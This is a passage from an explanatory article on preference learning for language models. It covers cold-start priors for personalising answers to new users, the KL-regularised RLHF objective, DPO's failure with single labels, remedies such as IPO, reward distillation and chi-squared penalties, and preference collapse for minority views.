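Both changes help the user who dislikes long answers, and after five choices they help equally. The group prior does so by stereotyping, which harms the quarter of the group who like long answers. Even after one of them makes five consistent choices, the model still doesn't predict that this user likes long answers. The weak prior avoids stereotyping but makes the model too sensitive to each choice, so a single mistaken choice cancels everything the population's data suggested.

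Arcanjo and colleagues provide evidence on both from seven datasets of choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards. Six come from surveys that asked people to choose between hypothetical options, and the seventh, from London, records trips people actually made. The table gives the accuracy of predictions for 100 new users per dataset, before the model had seen any of their choices.

| Choices about | Uninformed prior | Population average | Population average, adjusted for personal facts |
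|---|---|---|---|
| Travel between Swiss cities | 25.8% | 68.5% | 70.3% |
| Trips in London | 21.6% | 71.1% | 78.3% |
| New cars, United States | 33.6% | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| New cars, China | 36.3% | 50.5% | 50.1% |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5% | 65.8% | 66.0% |
| Beer | 35.1% | 46.1% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 74.1% | 74.5% |

Adjusting for facts such as age and income changed accuracy by less than 2 points on five of the seven datasets. The other two included facts closely tied to the choice itself, such as whether a traveller had a driving licence and which type of beer a drinker usually bought. This suggests that a developer could better predict whether someone likes long answers from how they use the product than from their age. Groups can still differ on average, as age groups did on the HUMAINE leaderboard, even when group membership does little to predict one person's preferences.

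An uninformed prior, which centres every weight on zero, scored 11 to 50 points lower than starting from the population average. On both travel datasets it did worse than random guessing. Arcanjo and colleagues explain that it favours options with extreme features, such as a very long or very cheap journey, so it is not neutral between options. The population average's lead shrank as users made choices, but it didn't disappear.

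### Asking instead of waiting

A few direct questions can replace many ordinary choices. If the model shows the new user a long and a short version of the same answer, her choice is much better evidence of the length she prefers than a choice between two unrelated answers would be.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first learns from complete profiles of earlier users which preferences go together. For each new user, it then picks the question whose answer should reveal most about her whole profile. The paper scores the system's answers on a scale where 0% is a generic answer and 100% is an answer written with full knowledge of her preferences. Answers based on the population average alone scored 72% to 82% across four subjects. Asking five questions raised this to 77% to 87%.

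Five selected questions did as well as six random ones, so careful selection helped much less than the correlations did. Without the correlations, the system learned only about the preferences the questions covered, and it barely improved on the population average even after many questions.

Asking users about their preferences can also make answers worse. Bose and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which 29% of leading models' attempts to find out a user's preferences led to a worse answer than a generic one. In their own tests, a model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions tended to ask everyone the same ones. It scored 55% on common-sense problems, compared with 72% for the population average. Their system has a subtler weakness in that it infers preferences it never asked about. If a user rejects a conversational tone, it may assume she also wants formal definitions.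 This stereotypes users by their answers instead of their age, and Bose and colleagues warn that the learned correlations could carry social biases. They tested on simulated users, so the results don't show how often real people would be misjudged.

Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, tested preference questions on 960 people. Their method, UserAlign, generates 20 text answers or 40 images and keeps track of all the preference weights the user might have. It shows the user the option that looks best so far and the one that beats it by the most under any of the remaining weights. After the user chooses, it discards all weights inconsistent with that choice.

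When participants chose recipes and other food suggestions by their own taste, the final answer beat the language model's default answer 79% of the time after 5 comparisons and 86% after 10. With randomly chosen pairs, it won 73% and 77% of the time, while an answer picked at random won only 44%. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking participants to compare answers, whichever pairs they saw. The advantage over random pairs was smaller for images, and it did not reach two standard errors in any of these tests. The advantage was clearer when participants played an assigned character, whose tastes may be more consistent than a real person's.

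UserAlign is fast because it assumes every answer is free of error, so one slip can rule out the user's true preferences. If the user's answers contradict each other, the method falls back on the maximum likelihood estimate, but it doesn't detect a slip that is consistent with the other answers. The repeat test, in which people judged the same responses three days later, implied that they pick their usual favourite about 85% of the time, even when they call it much better. At that rate, ten answers would contain at least one slip 80% of the time. Pădurean and colleagues argue that preferences are clear and stable within a short session on one task, which is plausible, but users could still click carelessly. The method also starts afresh with every request, so a user who makes ten requests a day would face the questions ten times.

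A developer can avoid some of these failures by making the prior stronger for some preferences than for others. Nearly everyone wants correct answers, so a few odd choices shouldn't lead a model to infer that a user prefers wrong ones. People differ more about length, so fewer choices should be enough to change the model's estimate. Arcanjo and colleagues tested a version of this idea by having a language model guess a new user's preferences. At first they gave every guess the same uncertainty. When they instead used the population's covariance, which records how much people differ on each preference and which preferences go together, the model learned faster from users' choices on six of the seven datasets.

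## How the starting model fills gaps in preference training

A personalised reward model treats a new user as average until her choices show otherwise. In preference training, a language model similarly falls back on the model that training started from. Developers call this the reference policy (a policy gives every possible answer a probability), and they penalise the new model for moving away from it. If two answers get the same reward, the best policy under this penalty keeps the reference policy's odds between them.

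### The starting model as a prior

For each prompt, standard RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart, multiplied by the penalty strength β. The solution is a product:

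$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a short proof. Rearranging the objective turns it into β log *Z* − β KL(π‖π\*). The first part is a constant and the second is largest when π equals π\*.

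Bayes' rule has the same form, since it multiplies a prior by the likelihood of the evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference policy as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. A low β gives the evidence more weight.

Suppose the reference policy gives answer 1 with probability 0.9 and answer 2 with probability 0.1, and the reward of answer 2 is higher by 1, which means that 73% of voters prefer it. Training multiplies the odds of answer 2, initially one to nine, by e^(1/β):

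| Penalty strength β | Odds multiplied by | Answer 2 after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | over 99.9% |

The value of β can thus determine whether answer 1 remains more likely than answer 2 after training. At β = 0.5, answer 2 overtakes answer 1 only if more than 75% of voters prefer it, while at β = 0.1 a 56% majority is enough. An answer that the reference policy never gives still has zero probability after training, whatever its reward.

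The comparison with Bayes' rule fails as votes accumulate. In an ordinary Bayesian calculation, each new vote adds evidence, so the prior matters less. In preference training, more votes only make the estimate of the reward gap more precise. If 73% of voters prefer answer 2, the gap is 1 whether there are a thousand votes or a million, and at β = 0.5 the trained model gives answer 2 only 45% of the time in either case.

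The formula also describes the policy training would reach if it ran to convergence, and developers may stop far from that point. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from the reference policy. At a given distance, the penalties raise the reward model's score without improving the true reward. The stopping time can therefore matter as much as β in practice.

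### One label and no limit

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It solves the product formula for the reward:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

The language model's own probabilities therefore imply a reward for every answer. DPO puts these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry equation, where the term with *Z* cancels because both answers share a prompt. The loss for a comparison in which answer *w* beat answer *l* is

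$$-\log\sigma(\beta h),\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

If a pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as *h* grows, so the best value of *h* is infinite. An unbeaten model on a leaderboard has the same problem. The penalty does not solve it, because an infinite reward gap divided by any finite β is still infinite, and the probability of the rejected answer goes to zero.

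Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider two answers, one of which 80% of people prefer. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often and β = 1, the product formula would give the better answer 80% of the time. With a single label, DPO's optimum always gives the answer chosen in that label, which has a 20% chance of being the worse one. With three labels per pair, all three would still agree 52% of the time, and DPO's optimum would again always give the chosen answer.

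Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove a general version, assuming that no answer appears in more than one comparison and that the model has a separate parameter for each answer. DPO's loss then reaches its minimum whenever every rejected answer has zero probability and every preferred answer has a probability above zero. Nearly all the probability can go to answers that appear nowhere in the data, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities in each pair.

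Fisch and colleagues note that β can slow the approach to this result but can't change it. An implied win rate of 99% requires βh to be 4.6. Reaching that value lowers the odds of the rejected answer by a factor of only 1.6 at β = 10, but by 99 at β = 1 and about 10²⁰ at β = 0.1. Two developers who use different values of β can therefore stop at the same loss with very different models.

### Early stopping and shared parameters

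Standard RLHF is partly protected from this problem because developers regularise the reward model or stop its training early, which keeps its scores finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that DPO loses this protection by dropping the reward model. Developers can also stop DPO early, but the right time to stop differs from pair to pair.

Fisch and colleagues use a toy model that ignores word order to show why preference training can make the preferred answer less likely. Suppose people prefer "the film was great" to "the film was dull". Three of the four words are the same, so training can only raise the probability of "great" and lower that of "dull". The model shifts probability towards "great great great great", and the preferred sentence becomes less likely. This happens faster when the two answers are similar, so stopping training early enough to protect similar pairs leaves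 the model undertrained on pairs that differ more.

Real language models don't have a separate parameter for each answer, so a vote on one answer also changes the probabilities of others, and conflicting votes on similar answers can keep the implied gaps finite. This weakens the zero-probability result, though perhaps not by much. Fisch and colleagues argue that a model with billions of parameters and one label per pair comes close to meeting their assumptions.

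Shared parameters also cause an error of their own. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that if no setting of the parameters can express the true rewards, DPO finds the closest fit, weighting each pair by how often people compared it. In their example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single parameter θ:

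$$\pi=\frac{1}{Z}\,\bigl(e^{\theta},\;e^{-\theta},\;1\bigr)$$

Raising the first answer's probability necessarily lowers that of the second, which is the best answer. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises θ to match the first answer's 73% win rate. At β = 1, the best answer's probability drops from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. Unlimited votes without errors would give the same result. Training the same model on the true rewards would lower θ and make the best answer more common.

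Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to the loss so that the implied rewards can fit the votes better. In their tests on language models, AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did. It corrects the misfit caused by shared parameters, which is a separate problem from having one label per pair.

### Remedies and their assumptions

**A fixed target.** Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, replaces DPO's loss with

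$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The IPO paper writes the penalty strength β as τ. The IPO loss is smallest at a finite *h*, so β again limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy. If the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and one of them always wins, IPO gives the winning answer 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1, whereas DPO gives it 100% of the time at both.

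IPO's fixed target amounts to assuming that the winner of every pair with one label leads by half a point of reward, or a 62% win rate. Like label smoothing, IPO sets the same target for one vote as for a thousand unanimous ones. An extra vote for a response can even shrink its lead. Fisch and colleagues show that if C beat B and B beat A, adding a vote for C over A narrows the gap between C and A by a third, because IPO then pulls that gap towards the same target as the other two gaps.

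IPO is guaranteed to have a unique solution only if the comparisons cover every answer the reference policy can give. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that IPO controls the ratio between two answers' probabilities but not how far each probability moves from the reference policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO on choices among three or four options, not on language models. When each pair of three options had one label and the labels formed a consistent order, DPO ended up always choosing the top option at every penalty strength, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy under a strong penalty.

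**Distillation.** Fisch and colleagues reintroduce a reward model, train it on the votes, and then adjust the language model until its implied reward gap βh matches the reward model's gap for each pair. Because the reward model's scores are finite, the rejected answer keeps some probability. The method assumes that the scores are roughly right and that the pairs cover the possible answers well. To hedge against a bad reward model, they also use five reward models at once, trained on samples in which the longer answer won between 20% and 80% of the time.

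They tested these methods on summaries of online posts, with 30,000 comparisons that a separate reward model had labelled. By selecting comparisons, they varied how often the longer summary won. When it won half the time or less, all the distillation methods beat both DPO and IPO, and the group of five reward models generally did best. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, where they introduced no such bias, the differences were small:

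| Comparison, judged by Gemini 1.0 Ultra | First wins | Second wins |
|---|---|---|
| DPO against the starting model | 64.2% | 34.8% |
| Five reward models against the starting model | 65.8% | 32.9% |
| Five reward models against DPO | 49.7% | 46.9% |
| One reward model against DPO | 48.2% | 48.2% |

The summary experiment changed which answers won but kept the number of labels fixed, so it is good evidence that distillation helps with skewed data but only indirect evidence that it helps when labels are scarce.

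Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak for answers that the data barely cover. They add a chi-squared penalty, which is based on the ratio π/π_ref instead of its logarithm. If rewards span a range *R*, the KL penalty allows an answer's probability to grow by a factor of up to about e^(R/β), and the combined penalty allows about 1 + R/β. At *R* = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. Suppose the reference policy gives an answer once in 10,000 times and its reward is 1 higher than that of every other answer. Training would raise that answer's probability to 69% with the KL penalty alone, but only to 0.09% with both penalties.

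An example adapted from Huang and colleagues shows when this caution pays. The reference policy gives a decent answer half the time, a poor one 49% of the time, and two rare answers 0.5% each. The decent answer has a reward of 0.5. One rare answer has a reward of 1, and the other two answers have 0. In about 13% of datasets with 100 comparisons, neither rare answer appears, so the votes can't show which one is good. If the reward model picks the wrong one, the results at β = 0.1 are:

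| | Wrong rare answer | Decent answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5% | 50% | 0.26 |
| KL penalty | 60% | 40% | 0.20 |
| KL and chi-squared penalties | 3% | 93% | 0.47 |

Training with the KL penalty leaves the model worse than it started. But a better β, about 0.2, would raise the KL result to 0.42, so much of the difference at this size comes from tuning. Huang and colleagues show that even with the best β, DPO falls further behind as the dataset grows and the rare answers become rarer. They also construct a harder case in which no β works.

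The guarantee assumes that votes follow the Bradley–Terry equation, that rewards stay within a known range, and that the compared answers came from the reference policy. The best β depends on quantities the developer doesn't know. When the reward model is right that a rare answer is good, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy still keeps that answer rare.

The chi-squared penalty alone would not fix the one-label problem, because the loss would still fall as the implied gap grew. Huang and colleagues therefore also cap the gap at twice the range of the rewards. Once the gap reaches that cap, a vote has no further effect.

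In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) take another pessimistic approach. They train several DPO-like models on separate parts of the data and favour answers on which the models agree. Their guarantee covers only the tabular setting, where the model can set each answer's probability freely.

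**Conformal pessimism.** Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, estimate from held-out votes how far to trust each comparison. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a pilot model by DPO on part of the labelled data.
2. Use the remaining labels to build a prediction set for each new pair, which lists the outcomes that the pilot model can't rule out. On average, these sets may miss a share γ of the actual votes.
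3. Convert each prediction set into a range of plausible reward gaps. On average, these ranges may miss a share α of the true gaps.
4. Train the final model on unlabelled pairs, assuming the least favourable reward gap in each range.

If the prediction set for a pair contains one outcome, the final model's target win rate is 1 − γ/α, which is 90% when γ = 0.02 and α = 0.2. If the set contains both outcomes, the target is 50%. For pairs with one predicted winner, the loss is the same as label smoothing with ε = γ/α, as long as the model favours that winner. The new part is using held-out votes to decide which pairs should have a winner.

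The guarantee requires the preference equation to be correct and the held-out votes to resemble future ones. It holds on average over pairs, so it can fail for a particular kind of prompt. Liu and colleagues also prove that the caution can leave a bias that adding unlabelled pairs doesn't remove.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained on rankings of six answers. The final model predicted pairwise preferences with 66.6% accuracy, against 66.5% for DPO. Its prediction sets, drawn from 720 possible rankings, were on average 2.78% smaller than DPO's at the same requested coverage. The method thus expressed uncertainty slightly more precisely but was hardly better at identifying the preferred answer. The experiment used γ = 0.20 and α = 0.30, a ratio of two-thirds. With pairs instead of rankings, these settings would give the final model a target win rate of 50% on every pair.

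The next table shows how often the fully trained model would give answer 2 under each of these methods. It uses the first example, in which the reference policy gives answer 2 only 10% of the time.

| Method | Evidence for answer 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | One vote | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| IPO | One vote | 15% | 23% | 94% |
| Conformal pessimism | Only predicted winner, 90% target | 50% | 90% | over 99.9% |
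| Distillation | Reward gap of 1 | 23% | 45% | over 99.9% |
| KL and chi-squared penalties | Reward gap of 1 | 15% | 20% | 72% |

The remedies make β matter again, but a low β can still turn modest evidence into near-certainty.

### How minority answers disappear

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for training that virtually eliminates answers preferred by a minority. They cite earlier work in which language models often gave the dominant opinion a probability of over 99%. In their simplest example, 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. Without a penalty, the model that maximises the reward always gives the majority's answer.

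Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference training methods, attribute preference collapse to a missing penalty. Xiao and colleagues also blame the KL penalty itself, because it passes on the reference policy's bias even if the reward model is perfect. Applying the product formula to the 51/49 example separates these causes from the effect of scarce labels:

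| Training | Reference policy's share for the minority answer | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward, no penalty | any | 0% |
| Exact reward, β = 0.01 | 50% | 2% |
| Exact reward, β = 0.1 | 50% | 40% |
| Exact reward, β = 1 | 50% | 49% |
| Exact reward, β = 1 | 10% | 10% |
| DPO with one label, any β | 50% | 0% or 100% |

In the first two rows, the penalty is missing or too weak, so training exaggerates a slight majority. In the fifth row, the penalty preserves an imbalance already in the reference policy. More votes would not change these results, because the reward is already exact. They would help only in the last row, where the outcome depends on a single vote.

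Xiao and colleagues point out that early stopping doesn't solve the problem either, because the policy that training is heading towards is itself biased. They also prove that replacing the KL penalty with another from the same general family, such as the chi-squared penalty, does not remove the bias.

Their own remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for varied answers, −log π(y). The best policy is then proportional to e^r, which reproduces the 51/49 split exactly and no longer depends on the reference policy. This is equivalent to using the KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives every answer the same probability.

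Such a prior causes trouble with real text because most possible strings of words are nonsense, and the reward model has never scored them against a sensible answer. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the bonus only to answers that resemble natural language. With this method, the KL divergence between the trained model and the preferences implied by the reward model was 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, compared with 2.23 and 1.16 under standard RLHF. The models thus followed the reward model's split more closely, but if that split came from one label per pair, it may still differ widely from what people prefer.

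Matching the split in people's preferences is also not always desirable. It helps when people ask for a drink suggestion, because a model that never mentions tea serves tea drinkers badly. But when 49% of voters prefer a wrong answer to a factual question, a model that matches the split gives that wrong answer 49% of the time.
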